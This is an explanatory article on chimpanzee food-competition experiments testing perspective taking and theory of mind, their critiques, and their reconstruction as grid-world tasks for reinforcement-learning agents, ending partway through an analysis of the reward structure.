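# Food competition tasks from chimpanzee research, rebuilt for reinforcement-learning agents

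## What did the chimpanzee food competition experiments find?

In a competitive feeding experiment, two animals compete for food that one of them, the dominant, may or may not have seen. The dominant wins any direct contest, so the animal being tested, the subordinate, does best by going for food the dominant does not know about. Comparative psychologists designed the experiment around 2000 to find out whether chimpanzees understand what others see. Computer scientists have since rebuilt it in simulation, with a program in the subordinate's place, which raises the question of whether an agent that learns only from reward can come to exploit what a rival has not seen. Success by an agent or a chimpanzee could mean that it represents the rival's view of the scene, or that it relies on something simpler that usually goes with being seen, such as which way the rival is facing.

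### Theory of mind and the tests for it

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states such as seeing, knowing, wanting and believing to others. The psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in 1978, in a paper that asked whether chimpanzees have this ability. They described it as a "system of inferences". Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues (2022) adopt that phrase in *Experimental designs and facets of evidence for computational theory of mind* because nobody can observe a mental state directly.

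It is hard to test whether a chimpanzee understands what another one sees, because animals usually react to what they see. A chimpanzee that sees danger screams and runs, and a second chimpanzee can respond to the scream without any idea of what the first one saw. A useful test therefore needs a situation in which the subject and the other individual have different information, and a behaviour that shows whether the subject has registered the difference.

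Experimenters can test whether children understand false beliefs by asking them questions. In the Sally-Anne test, a child watches a doll called Sally put a marble in a basket and leave. While Sally is away, a second doll, Anne, moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. The right answer is the basket, because Sally has the false belief that the marble is still there. Children who answer from their own knowledge say the box. Children start to answer correctly at around age four.

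Perspective taking, or working out what another individual sees, is a simpler ability than attributing false beliefs. The developmental psychologist John Flavell divided it into two levels. At level 1, a child knows that someone else can see a thing that she cannot, or the reverse. At level 2, she also knows how the thing looks from the other person's position. If a picture of a turtle lies flat on a table between a child and an adult, a child at level 1 knows that the adult can see the turtle, but only a child at level 2 knows that a turtle that looks upright to her looks upside down to the adult.

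### Why the chimpanzees competed

By the late 1990s, chimpanzees had done poorly in laboratory tests of whether they understand what others see, know and believe. When they could beg from either of two people, they preferred one who faced them to one whose back was turned, but they were as likely to choose a person with a bucket over his head as one without. Most ignored a person's gaze towards the container that held food. In one experiment, chimpanzees learned to prefer the advice of someone who had seen the food being hidden to that of someone who had not, but only over many trials with feedback after each, so they may have learned a rule about some incidental cue. In 1999, seven apes passed the preliminary stages of a nonverbal false-belief test, but all seven failed the test itself.

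Field reports were more encouraging. Jane Goodall described a chimpanzee that had spotted fruit in a tree and would not look at it until the others had left. Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008) recount that the new design came from noticing that nearly all the laboratory failures had required the animals to communicate cooperatively with humans, while many of the suggestive reports from the wild involved competition with other chimpanzees. A chimpanzee may well never have anyone point out food that both could eat, but it routinely has to outwit rivals for food.

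Later work supported this reasoning. Hare and Tomasello (2004), in *Chimpanzees are more skilful in competitive than in cooperative cognitive tasks*, gave chimpanzees cooperative and competitive versions of two tasks. The chimpanzees did better in the competitive version of both.

The chimpanzees also received no training for the task. They had years of experience with rivals, but nobody had rewarded them over hundreds of trials for solving this particular problem.

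### What the rival can see

In *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see* (conspecifics are members of the same species), Hare, Call and colleagues (2000) had a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee compete for two pieces of food. The two apes waited in cages on opposite sides of a middle cage, each behind a guillotine door. The experimenters first raised both doors a little, so that each ape could see the food and the other ape peering in, and then opened them fully. Dominance depended on the pairing, so most individuals played both roles.

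Dominants took virtually all the food that they could see and easily reach. In the basic barrier test, one piece of food lay in the open and another lay on the subordinate's side of a small opaque barrier, so the subordinate could see both pieces but the dominant could see only the one in the open. Subordinates took significantly more of the pieces hidden from the dominant than of the visible ones (P < 0.01, eight animals), according to the review by Call (2001), *Chimpanzee social cognition*.

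This result alone is weak evidence, because a subordinate that waits to see where its rival goes and then heads the other way will also end up with the hidden piece. The experimenters therefore gave the subordinate a small head start, and on some trials they kept the dominant's door shut until the subordinate had committed to a choice. Subordinates still preferred the hidden food.

Hare, Addessi and colleagues (2003), in *Do capuchin monkeys, Cebus apella, know what conspecifics do and do not see?*, ran the contest with 27 pairs of capuchin monkeys, as many as in the chimpanzee study. When both monkeys entered at once and one piece was hidden from the dominant, subordinates took 76.3% of the hidden pieces and 2.7% of the visible ones. When subordinates had a head start, they no longer went for the hidden piece first. The simplest explanation is that, when both entered at once, the subordinates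 were watching where the dominant went.

Other controls tested alternative explanations for the subordinates' choices. To check whether chimpanzees just like to eat beside a barrier, the experimenters replaced the opaque barrier with a transparent one, which these animals had never encountered in a contest. The ten animals tested showed no significant preference for either piece. A null result in ten animals is weak evidence by itself, but if they simply liked barriers, the preference should have remained. To check whether something in the dominant's behaviour warned the subordinate off certain food, the experimenters hid food on the dominant's side of a barrier, where only the dominant could see it. When released, the subordinate chose at random. When the same individuals played the dominant and their rival could see only one of the pieces, they took that piece first, since it was at risk,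 and collected the hidden one afterwards.

The results are mixed. In *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?*, Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli (2002) argue that only the subordinate's first approach is relevant to perspective taking, since it may end up with the hidden piece only because nothing else is left. Their chimpanzees obtained more hidden than visible food but did not reliably choose the hidden food first.

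### What the rival has seen

The experiments described so far concern what the dominant can see at the moment of choice. In *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001) turned to what the dominant had seen shortly before. They tested twelve chimpanzees at the Yerkes primate centre in the United States, nine of which served as subordinates, in 33 pairs. Two opaque cloth bags stood two metres apart in the middle cage, closer to the dominant's door than to the subordinate's. A single piece of fruit always lay on the subordinate's side of one of the bags, so the dominant could never see it when the subordinate chose. Conditions differed only in what the dominant had seen during baiting, when food was placed or moved before the competitors were released. The subordinate watched all of the baiting and could see whether the dominant's door was ajar or shut.

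| Condition | Dominant's door ajar | Dominant's door shut | What the dominant knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | Fruit goes behind one bag | | Where the fruit is |
| Uninformed | | Fruit goes behind one bag | Only that there is fruit somewhere |
| Control misinformed | Fruit goes behind one bag, then moves to the other | | Where the fruit is now |
| Misinformed | Fruit goes behind one bag | Fruit moves to the other bag | Only where the fruit was |

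These four became the standard conditions, and Michelson and colleagues note that most later versions of the test compare at least these.

Each pair completed four trials of every condition. In all of these trials, the experimenters shut the dominant's door before release and kept it shut until the subordinate's hand touched the floor of the middle cage. If the subordinate had not moved after 30 seconds, they let the dominant in. Always getting a head start might have taught subordinates to grab the food regardless of the condition, so each session also included two trials with fruit in the open and both animals released together.

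Subordinates obtained more food when the dominant was uninformed or misinformed than in the matching control (P < 0.01 for each comparison). In both comparisons, the test statistic was the highest possible for eight animals, so all eight subordinates whose scores differed between conditions did better when the dominant was uninformed or misinformed. The ninth scored the same in both conditions.

Subordinates also held back from the bags more often when the dominant had watched the baiting than when it was uninformed (P < 0.01). Six of seven held back more often with an informed dominant than with a misinformed one, but this difference was not significant (P = 0.109). On some trials with an informed dominant, subordinates sat in their own cage for the full 30 seconds, even though the way was open, and stared across at the closed door.

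The subordinates' performance did not change detectably over the four sessions, which suggests they did not learn this during the experiment. Uninformed dominants were not noticeably less keen than informed ones, failing to approach on 11% of trials compared with 7.6%. The misinformed condition helps address the concern that a dominant looks threatening while it watches someone hide food. The dominant watched food being hidden in both the misinformed trials and their controls, yet subordinates behaved differently in the two.

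Michelson and colleagues liken the misinformed condition to the Sally-Anne test. In both, an object moves while somebody is not looking. But a child taking the Sally-Anne test has to say where Sally will look, while the subordinate chimpanzee only has to decide whether to go for the fruit. A subordinate that registered only that the dominant did not see the fruit put there would go for it in both the uninformed and misinformed conditions, even if it did not expect the dominant to search behind the wrong bag.

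The second experiment tested whether subordinates keep track of who has seen what. Eight subordinates took part, two of them new to the 2001 tests. A dominant watched the baiting, then its door closed and 90 seconds passed. On half the trials, the experimenters used this time to replace it with another dominant that had been elsewhere during the baiting. They then raised the dominant's door 15 centimetres to show the subordinate which rival it faced, shut it again and released the subordinate before the dominant. Subordinates obtained more food against the replacement (P < 0.01). Seven scored differently on the two kinds of trial, and all seven did better against the replacement, again as predicted. The baiting looked the same on both kinds of trial, so a rule such as "stay away if the far door was open while the food went down" cannot explain the difference.

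The effect disappeared when the experiments used two pieces of food. In the uninformed version, the dominant saw one piece go behind one bag, and an experimenter put the second piece behind the other bag while the dominant's door was shut. In the misinformed version, the dominant saw both pieces go behind the same bag, and an experimenter moved one of them after the door closed. Subordinates were expected to pick the piece whose location the dominant did not know, but they showed no significant preference in either version, although the small differences ran in the predicted direction.

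Hare and colleagues attribute this result to the set-up. With food behind both bags, there was less to compete over. Many dominants also found it easier to follow the subordinate to whichever bag it approached first. They did this on 34% of trials, and one did it on 88%. What a dominant saw hardly matters if it follows the subordinate anyway. The researchers also allow that keeping track of two hidings at once may have overloaded the animals. The first explanation is plausible, and the rates of following give it some support, but it was proposed after the results were known. Chimpanzees had chosen well between two pieces when a barrier hid one of them from the dominant at that moment. After the 2001 study, nobody had yet shown that they could choose by remembering which piece the dominant had seen, which simulated versions of the task often require.

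The researchers credited chimpanzees with level 1 perspective taking but not level 2, and said that the results need not mean the animals understand beliefs. They suggested that a subordinate may "rewind the tape", noting what the dominant sees during baiting and later acting as if the dominant were looking at that scene now. Whether the experiments establish even level 1 is still disputed.

### From cages to grid worlds

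Programmers who rebuild the contest usually start from a grid world, a board of squares that may each hold a wall, a piece of food or an agent. At each time step, an agent can take a simple action, such as turning or moving to the next square. The program can work out lines of sight exactly, so the experimenter knows for certain what the rival has had in view, which isn't possible with a chimpanzee peering under a door.

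The subordinate's behaviour comes from a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable values called weights. Its input is a list of numbers describing the board, for example a 1 for every square that contains food and a 0 for every other square. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple curve or threshold to the next layer. The last layer produces the output. Training adjusts the weights, which start out random and produce useless output.

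One way to train a network is supervised learning, which uses examples paired with the right answers. The input might be a record of a baiting, and the answer might be the square the dominant then walked to. The training procedure measures how far the network's output is from the answer, changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over thousands or millions of examples.

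Reinforcement learning provides no right answers. At each step t the world is in some state s, which is everything there is to know about the board. The agent takes an action a and receives a reward r, a number that might be positive for reaching food and negative for running into the dominant. The rule by which it chooses is its policy, written π(a | s): the probability of taking action a in state s. Training looks for a policy with the highest expected total reward,

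r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In practice the agent tries things out, and the procedure makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than expected. Nothing in this sum mentions seeing or knowing. If the policy ends up sensitive to what the dominant has seen, that is because the sensitivity paid.

An agent usually sees only part of the state, such as the squares in front of it that no wall blocks. This is called partial observability, and the agent's policy has to work from these limited observations. Memory then becomes important, and the two chimpanzee studies differ sharply in how much of it they require. In the 2000 contest, the subordinate could see everything it needed: two pieces of food, a barrier and a rival's position. In the 2001 conditions, the scene at the moment of choice was the same whether the dominant was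 informed or not. A policy that used only the current observation would have to act the same way in all of those conditions, so an agent can pass only if its network retains information from the baiting.

One of the chimpanzee studies' main safeguards, that the apes had no training on the task, is also lost with reinforcement learning. A simulated agent learns through huge numbers of rewarded trials, which were what made the earlier chimpanzee results so hard to interpret. The closest substitute is to test whether the agent generalises to kinds of situation that were absent from its training, just as the transparent barrier was new to the chimpanzees.

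## Why does passing such a test not settle what the subject represents?

A subject that does well in a new kind of situation has learned something general. That could be an understanding of what rivals see and know, or a rule about how rivals behave after facing the food.

### The logical problem

Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, argue that food competition experiments cannot show whether chimpanzees attribute mental states to others or only read behaviour, which means predicting what others will do from observable facts and learned regularities. They accept that chimpanzees form abstract categories of behaviour. For example, a chimpanzee can form a general concept of a threat display, which includes pursed lips and bristling hair, and expect a charge or a blow to follow without learning about each rival separately.

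If a subordinate concludes that the dominant knows where the fruit is, it must infer this from something observable, such as the dominant facing the fruit through an open door. But that observation alone gives the subordinate enough information to stay away, so the further inference about what the dominant knows need not change its behavior. The table applies this reasoning to the 2001 experiments.

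| What happened | Behaviour reader's grounds | Mind reader's grounds | Both predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | The dominant was there, facing the fruit as it went down | It saw the fruit, so it knows where it is | Hold back |
| Uninformed | The dominant was not there when the fruit went down | It did not see, so it does not know | Go for the fruit |
| Control misinformed | The dominant was facing the fruit as it went to its present place | It saw the move, so it knows where the fruit is now | Hold back |
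| Misinformed | The dominant was not there when the fruit went to its present place | It did not see the move, so it does not know | Go for the fruit |
| A different dominant appears after baiting | This individual was not there | This individual did not see | Go for the fruit |

Replacing one dominant with another rules out the possibility that the subject is following a crude rule about open doors, but it could still be following a rule about which individual was present and facing the food. Povinelli and Vonk expect any further control that depends on looking, facing or being present to have the same limitation: "Control will chase control with no end in sight."

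Let o be everything the subordinate has observed so far, such as the dominant's position, its heading and the state of its door. A subordinate with theory of mind uses o to infer a mental state, m = f(o), and then chooses an action, a = g(o, m). A behaviour reader chooses an action directly from o, a = h(o). Because m depends only on o, the rule h(o) = g(o, f(o)) produces the same action in every situation. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out h if h can be any rule. An experiment can only make h implausible, by putting the subject in a situation for which neither experience nor evolution is likely to have supplied the right rule. A trained neural network's whole policy is some h, and the open question is whether its internal calculation includes anything that plays the part of m.

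Defenders of chimpanzee theory of mind often call their explanation simpler because the alternative seems to be a long list of learned responses. Povinelli and Vonk reply that behaviour reading does not mean a list of responses. Both sides credit chimpanzees with abstract representations of behaviour, and the defenders add representations of mental states. This addition makes their theory less economical unless it explains something that representations of behaviour alone do not.

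Their argument also counts against the main reason for using competition. Evolution and experience are most likely to have given the animals good rules about observable behaviour in familiar contests over food. A natural task may therefore bring out an animal's best performance but reveal little about how the animal achieves it.

### Do subordinates choose the hidden food first?

Some behaviour-based explanations do not involve the rival's gaze. Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli noticed that in captivity dominants tend to take the food in the open, while subordinates tend to eat along walls and beside objects, often with their backs turned. Subordinates might therefore choose food beside a barrier out of habit, whether or not the barrier blocks the dominant's view. They call this the peripheral feeding hypothesis.

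They ran eight experiments with seven chimpanzees that had lived together since infancy, six of which served as subordinates. The first two repeated preliminary tests from the 2000 study and gave the same results, but in these tests the food hidden from the dominant was also easier for the subordinate to reach.

The third was the barrier test. Hare and colleagues had scored a subordinate's choice by agreeing, after the trial, which piece it seemed to be heading for when it was about halfway there. Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli found that their own chimpanzees often walked straight over a piece of food on the way to the rival's door, so they recorded the first piece each subordinate reached for and touched, and checked the scoring against video. When subordinates ended up with just one piece, it was usually the hidden one (p < 0.02), but they showed no preference for it in their first reach (p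 > 0.78). The subordinate favoured the visible piece in eight of the 19 pairs, the hidden piece in four and neither in seven.

Two revised versions gave similar results. In the fourth experiment, the researchers added a decoy barrier and trained the rivals not to expect food behind barriers, because rivals had started to look there as soon as they came in. Subordinates again tended to keep the hidden piece (p = 0.054) without reliably reaching for it first. In the fifth, subordinates reached through a hole in a transparent door, which protected them from the rival while they chose. They responded on 97% of trials, compared with roughly half in the fourth experiment, but still showed no preference in their first reach (p = 0.84).

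The sixth experiment tested the two explanations against each other. The barrier hid one piece of food completely, hid half of it, stood in front of it but was transparent, or stood to one side and hid nothing. A subordinate that considers the rival's view should favour the food by the barrier only when the barrier hides it completely. Subordinates came closest to showing a preference when the barrier stood to one side (p = 0.057), but this did not recur when the researchers repeated the test in the seventh experiment. In the eighth, the researchers put out a single piece of food and timed how long subordinates took to move it. Average times ranged from 63 to 82 seconds and did not differ significantly between barriers.

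These results do not establish peripheral feeding either, since that hypothesis predicted an equally strong preference when the barrier hid the food completely. Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli concede that it also does not easily explain the 2001 experiments, in which the fruit lay beside a bag in every condition. With six subordinates, a real but modest preference could easily go undetected. Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli also placed the two pieces of food closer together than in the original study, 1.25 metres apart, because of an error in an early draft of the 2000 paper.

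Juliane Bräuer, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello repeated the contest in 2007 and again found that subordinates preferred the hidden food. *Vicarious representation*, a paper on theories of social cognition, treats the dispute over the original result as settled by a replication with sufficient controls. The preference is probably real, though it seems to depend on how the contest is set up. Replication does not solve the logical problem, because a behaviour reader would show the same preference.

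### What would count as evidence?

In 2007, Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli tried to specify what a convincing test would require. According to Michelson and colleagues, Penn and Povinelli define theory of mind as a function, f_ToM, that a subject uses to infer another agent's mental state, taking only what the subject perceives as input. The definition does not specify how the function works, so it could be a set of explicit rules, an act of imagination or part of a neural network.

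Penn and Povinelli then ask for behaviour that the subject could not have produced without such a function. In the notation above, the experimenter has to show that any h the subject could plausibly have acquired would have failed, not just that f is one way to reach the right choice. Penn and Povinelli proposed two experiments.

In the opaque visor test, the subject learns something about seeing that it can learn only from its own experience. The test is based on a suggestion by the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, and Povinelli and Vonk had described a version with buckets. A chimpanzee plays with a red bucket and a blue one. With the red bucket over her head she is in total darkness, but with the blue one she can still see. She then meets two people, one wearing each bucket, and can beg from either. If she begs from the person in the blue bucket, her past observations of others can't explain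 the choice, because she had never seen anyone wear either bucket before. This only works if the colour is arbitrary and she really has never seen others use the buckets. Ordinary buckets and blindfolds are unsuitable because a chimpanzee may have learned how people behave when something covers their eyes.

The second proposal, systematic competitive feeding, keeps the contest over food but varies it much more thoroughly. It has three stages.

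1. The subject learns to fetch food with no competitor present.
2. It competes with a dominant, and goes on to the next stage only if it learns to leave contested food alone.
3. It faces at least eight scenarios with several buckets, two of which always receive food during baiting. The scenarios differ only in the schedule by which the experimenters place and move food, block the dominant's view and release the animals.

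In the informed control, the dominant watches everything. In the partially uninformed scenario, it sees only one of the two pieces go into a bucket. If it has seen only the smaller piece, it will go for that one, and the subject can safely take the larger. In two more scenarios, the experimenters remove food, with the dominant informed in one and uninformed in the other. The other four, called moved, replaced, misinformed and swapped, involve further changes after the first baiting.

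Many simple rules fail because the trials vary. Suppose the dominant watches the larger piece go into bucket A and the smaller into bucket B, and the experimenters then swap the pieces out of its sight. The dominant will go to A, so the subject should go to B. The rule "avoid any bucket that the dominant watched someone fill" doesn't help, because the dominant watched both being filled. The rule "avoid the larger piece if the dominant has ever faced it" wrongly sends the subject to A.

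A more elaborate rule, that rivals go to the place where they were last facing the larger piece, still succeeds. That rule uses only observable facts, so systematic competitive feeding does not meet the strict standard that Povinelli and Vonk set in 2003. The task still narrows the possible explanations. To pass every scenario without training on them, a behaviour reader would need a rule that records where the food was when the rival last faced it, separately from where the food is now. Such a rule does most of what a representation of the rival's belief would do.

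### The goggles experiments

The visor test became known as the goggles experiment, after Heyes's original version with two pairs of mirrored goggles. Few researchers attempted it. An early study tested chimpanzees with buckets that had opaque and see-through visors, and found no sign that the chimpanzees used their own experience.

In *The goggles experiment*, Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2015) ran two versions of the test at a chimpanzee sanctuary in Uganda. In the first, 25 chimpanzees learned either that a mask was opaque or that it was see-through when held close to the eyes. A person then held such a mask to her face and turned towards a toy. The chimpanzees looked at that toy on about 60% of trials, whichever mask they had experienced. Eighteen-month-old infants had passed a very similar test with blindfolds.

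Eighteen chimpanzees took part in the second version, which was competitive. A person sat behind two boxes of food and pulled the food away if she saw a hand reach in. One box had an opaque lid, and the other had a lid of black fly screen. The chimpanzees could see through the screen when it was propped open but not when it was shut, while the person could see through it in both positions. On each trial, she showed the chimpanzee both lids open, then closed them and baited the boxes. When the chimpanzee chose, both lids looked opaque to it, so it had to remember which one it had been able to see through. The person kept her body centred and looked down between the boxes so that the chimpanzee could not use her posture as a cue.

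The chimpanzees chose the box with the opaque lid more often than chance (P = 0.036). They also did so when the other lid was plainly transparent (P = 0.020), but had no significant preference when the person left the room (P = 0.36). Their choices did not improve with practice, so they were unlikely to be just learning which lid led to a reward.

The effect was small, however. Karg and colleagues give a rate of 56% for the opaque box, close to the 57% in an earlier study with opaque and transparent tunnels. In each 24-trial condition, that is between one and two more choices of the opaque box than guessing would produce. Six chimpanzees scored above 50% with both the screen and the transparent lid, but none of those individual scores was significant. At the end of training, when they could go by which way the person was facing, the same animals had chosen correctly at least 83% of the time.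 They evidently found it much easier to use a visible cue they had practised with than to use a remembered fact about a lid.

Karg and colleagues also discuss an explanation that their design does not rule out. A chimpanzee might learn that the screen can be seen through, and then imagine an unbroken line from the person's eyes to the food. The psychologist Gergely Csibra raised a similar objection in 1998. He argued that an animal may understand seeing as a physical relation between eyes and object without understanding that seeing gives the other individual a representation of the world. On this view, even a perfect score would not establish theory of mind.

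Experiments with other methods and species have given mixed results. Kano et al. (2019) gave great apes experience of a new barrier that was either translucent or opaque, then showed them a person behind it while an object moved. Apes that knew the barrier as opaque looked towards the place where the person would mistakenly search. In *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* (Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner, 2016), ravens heard other ravens through a wall with a peephole, and guarded their hidden food when the peephole was open but not when it was closed. They could not have been reacting to where a rival was facing, because no rival was in view. They could still have been following a general rule about openings and nearby ravens, but the rule would have to come from their own experience of looking through the hole. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* reports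 a negative result for a comparable test in dogs.

Twenty years after his book *Folk Physics for Apes*, Povinelli wrote that it had been considerably too optimistic about such experiments. He now calls the logical problem the Asymmetric Dependency Problem: a subject must represent behaviour before it can attribute a mental state, but it can represent behaviour without attributing one.

### One explanation or many rules?

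Many researchers find several separate results more persuasive than any single test. Each result has some behaviour-based explanation, but a new result often needs a new one. For example, the "evil eye" hypothesis is that subordinates avoid any food that a rival has looked at. Kaminski and colleagues tested it with a game, described in *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*, in which two chimpanzees took turns to pick from three buckets. Both animals saw food go into one bucket, and only the subject saw food go into another. When the competitor had already chosen, out of the subject's sight, the subject avoided the food that both had seen, which was probably gone by then. When the subject chose first, it had no reason to avoid either. A chimpanzee that avoided whatever its rival had looked at would have avoided the same food in both cases.

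The psychologist Andrew Whiten made this kind of argument more exact. Suppose four cues each indicate that a rival can see some food: the rival's face turned towards the food, a transparent barrier, a see-through lid, and an open peephole. Suppose also that three responses are useful: holding back, taking the threatened piece first, and hiding the food elsewhere. Linking every cue directly to every response would take 4 × 3 = 12 rules. If all four cues feed into one internal variable, "the rival sees it", and that variable controls all three responses, 4 + 3 = 7 links are enough. Such an animal could also use a fifth cue correctly for all three responses after learning one new link.

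Povinelli and Vonk answer that the variable in the middle could be an abstraction about behaviour, such as "the rival has had an open line to the food". They are right, so economy alone can't settle whether the variable represents a mental state or only behaviour. But the two descriptions differ less in what they predict as the variable draws on more varied evidence and controls more decisions. Part of the disagreement is then about what to call a mental-state concept. The rest is a factual question about whether the subject has one such variable or a collection of separate cues. Researchers can investigate that in animals by observing behaviour in new situations, and in an artificial network they can also examine the internal activity.

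### What computer models add

A computer model spells out every part of a proposed mechanism, so it can show whether that mechanism produces the behaviour. Western scrub-jays hide food and tend to move it later if another bird was watching. They keep track of which individual watched which hiding place, and birds that have stolen food are more likely to move their own. These habits look like good evidence that the birds reason about what others know.

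In 2012, Elske van der Vaart, Rineke Verbrugge and Charlotte Hemelrijk built a simulated bird that cannot represent another's mind. It becomes stressed when an onlooker is present, especially a dominant one, and when it fails to find food where it expects it. Stress makes it want to hide more food. Combined with a standard model of memory with imperfect recall, this mechanism reproduced several of the jays' patterns. The simulated bird moved more food if another had watched it, and its behaviour depended on the onlooker's rank and on how near to the onlooker it had hidden the food. This weakens the claim that behaviour-based accounts need a separate rule for every finding, since one general mechanism produced several findings as side effects. It does not show that real jays work that way. James Thom and Nicola Clayton tested the idea in living birds the following year and concluded that stress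 could not explain why the birds moved food.

Primate data are noisy, and an animal that understands what its rival sees may not always act on it. Horschler, Berke and colleagues turned competing theories of what primates understand about seeing into computer models and compared the models' performance with the animals' (*Multiple representational theories explain non-human primate perspective-taking*). They extended this work in *Differences Between Human and Non-Human Primate Theory of Mind* (2023). Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda note in *Leveraging first-person experience to infer third-person beliefs in a competitive gridworld task* that the comparison covered seven models of varying complexity, with an adjustable value for how much the animal relies on its inferences about others.

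That adjustable value makes weak results hard to interpret. If a chimpanzee considers the rival's view on a fraction w of trials, always choosing correctly on those, and guesses between two boxes on the rest, it will be correct on w + (1 − w)/2 of all trials. The 56% in the lid experiment gives w = 0.12, or about one trial in eight. A chimpanzee that fully understood seeing but rarely used that understanding would get the same score as one that relied on a crude, slightly informative cue. The earlier paper's title indicates that more than one theory can account for the primate results. An experimenter who can run an agent through many thousands of trials has much less trouble with chance variation, but an average score still does not identify the mechanism.

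Quillien and Taylor-Davies (2025), in *Factive mindreading reflects the optimal use of limited cognitive resources*, looked for strategies that predict others well within the limits of a small mind. Across a range of social environments, the best strategy was to track what others know rather than what they believe. They call this factive mindreading, because knowledge, unlike belief, can only be of facts. A factive mindreader correctly predicts rivals that know where the food is and rivals that have no idea. It fails with rivals that have false beliefs, and with rivals that are right by accident, such as one that saw food in a box but did not see somebody take it out and put it back.

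Recording whether a rival knows where the food is takes less effort than recording what the rival believes. If there are five boxes and the subject already knows which one holds the food, it needs only one more yes-or-no fact to record whether the rival knows too. To record what the rival believes, it must distinguish six possibilities, one for each box and one for having no idea, and keep them separate from its own knowledge of where the food is.

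The model succeeds and fails in a pattern that resembles that of young children and non-human primates. This pattern fits the results of Kaminski and colleagues' turn-taking game, in which chimpanzees took account of what a competitor knew but not of what it falsely believed, while six-year-old children did both. It fits less well with the results of Kano et al., in which apes' eye movements anticipated a mistaken search. The model also changes how a failure can be interpreted. A subject that succeeds against uninformed rivals but not misinformed ones could be following the rival's heading, or it could be representing what the rival knows but be unable to represent a false belief.

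## How was the task rebuilt for a reinforcement-learning agent, and did the agent learn it?

Between 2017 and 2020, a group at the University of Tartu in Estonia rebuilt the food competition task for a simulated agent. Nobody recorded what the chimpanzees had learned about rivals before they reached the laboratory, but a simulated agent starts with no experience of rivals, and the experimenter controls everything it observes and every reward it receives.

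In *What deep learning can tell us about higher cognitive functions like mindreading?*, Aru and Vicente (2018) chose a contest over food because it has an obvious quantity to reward and does not depend on language or on skills like self-control, as the Sally-Anne test and other standard tests of human theory of mind do. They concede that the contest has drawbacks as a model because people do not naturally compete in this way, and because the brain of an awake chimpanzee is hard to study, which makes it difficult to compare what the network represents with what the animal represents.

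### The simulator and a first attempt

The group wrote its own simulator, the Artificial Primate Environment Simulator. *APES* (Labash, Tampuu and colleagues, 2018) describes a square board on which the user can place agents, food, walls that block both movement and sight, and water that blocks only movement. Each item has a table of probabilities that determines where it can appear at the start of an episode, which is one run of the contest. At every step, the program calculates which squares each agent can see, based on the agent's position, heading, angle of view and range, using a method called shadow casting that marks the squares behind an obstacle as hidden.

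In the group's first contest, described in Labash's (2017) master's thesis, *Using Deep Reinforcement Learning to Solve Perspective-Taking Task*, the dominant explored the board until it saw the food and then took the shortest path to it. The subordinate earned 1000 points for reaching the food first and lost 100 whenever it came within one or two squares of the dominant, depending on the experiment. These rewards didn't depend directly on what the dominant could see, but visibility still mattered because, as in the chimpanzee contest, a dominant that saw the food went and took it.

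Labash first trained the subordinate to find food alone and only later added the dominant. For the final tests, Labash kept the dominant still in 12 fixed layouts and ran 614 networks through them, and only 11 passed. Some of those may have passed by luck because so many networks were tested, and the scoring was lenient. In one layout, the subordinate could see the food but not the dominant, and according to the test description, it should have eaten. The network Labash picked as the best of the 11 moved in loops and left the food alone, but this still counted as a pass.

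One of the thesis's ideas for later work is to punish the subordinate simply for eating food in the dominant's view. The group's next version used that rule.

### The published contest

Labash, Aru and colleagues (2020), in *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, reduced the contest to one piece of food, one subordinate that learns and one dominant that does not, with no walls. The subordinate starts somewhere in the leftmost column, facing east. The dominant and the food start on different squares of the same 5 × 5 area, and the dominant can face in any of four directions. Both agents can see a long way and have a 180-degree field of view. An episode ends when the subordinate eats the food or after 100 steps.

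The subordinate receives +1000 for eating food the dominant does not see, −1000 for eating food the dominant sees, and −0.1 for every step.

The dominant does not move during an episode. Labash, Aru and colleagues (2019), in a preprint also called *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, say its heading changes only between episodes, and their count of possible states rules out a change of position. On an 11 × 11 board, there are 25 × 24 = 600 ways to place the dominant and the food within a 5 × 5 area, and the dominant has four possible headings. The subordinate can be on any of 120 squares with any of four headings. This gives 600 × 4 × 120 × 4 = 1,152,000 states, exactly the number in the preprint. If the dominant could walk around, it could leave the 5 × 5 area and there would be many more states.

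This contest is much simpler than the one the chimpanzees faced. The dominant never goes for the food or chases anyone, and the penalty of 1000 stands in for what a real dominant would do. Since neither the dominant nor the food moves, any food the dominant sees at the start is still in its view when the subordinate eats. The task therefore has no equivalent of the uninformed and misinformed conditions of 2001, in which the subordinate had to consider what its rival had seen earlier.

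Without walls, the dominant's view is also easy to describe. A dominant that faces north sees the food if the food is in its own row or any row further north, whatever the column. In general, let d be the dominant's position, f the position of the food and h a step of one square in the direction the dominant faces. The dominant sees the food when

(f − d) · h ≥ 0,

where the left-hand side is the number of squares by which the food lies ahead of the dominant, negative if the food is behind it. To get this right, the subordinate has to combine the dominant's position, its heading and the position of the food. No single one of them is enough.

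The subordinate can see all three at the start, because its 180-degree view to the east from the leftmost column covers the whole board. The task becomes partially observable only once the subordinate moves and turns, because the dominant or the food may then drop out of its view.

### What the rewards favour

Let p be the probability, given what the subordinate has learned to tell from its observations, that the dominant sees the food. Ignoring the cost of steps, the expected reward for eating is

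1000(1 − p) − 1000p = 1000(1 − 2p).

This is positive when p is below one half. An agent that is 80% sure the food is safe expects to gain 600 points from eating it, and one that is 40% sure expects to lose 200.

The penalty for each step raises the threshold very slightly. An agent that never eats loses 0.1 on each of 100 steps and finishes with −10, while an agent that reaches the food in ten steps loses only 1 in step penalties. Eating is therefore better when 1000(1 − 2p) − 1 is greater than −10, which means when p is below 0.5045.

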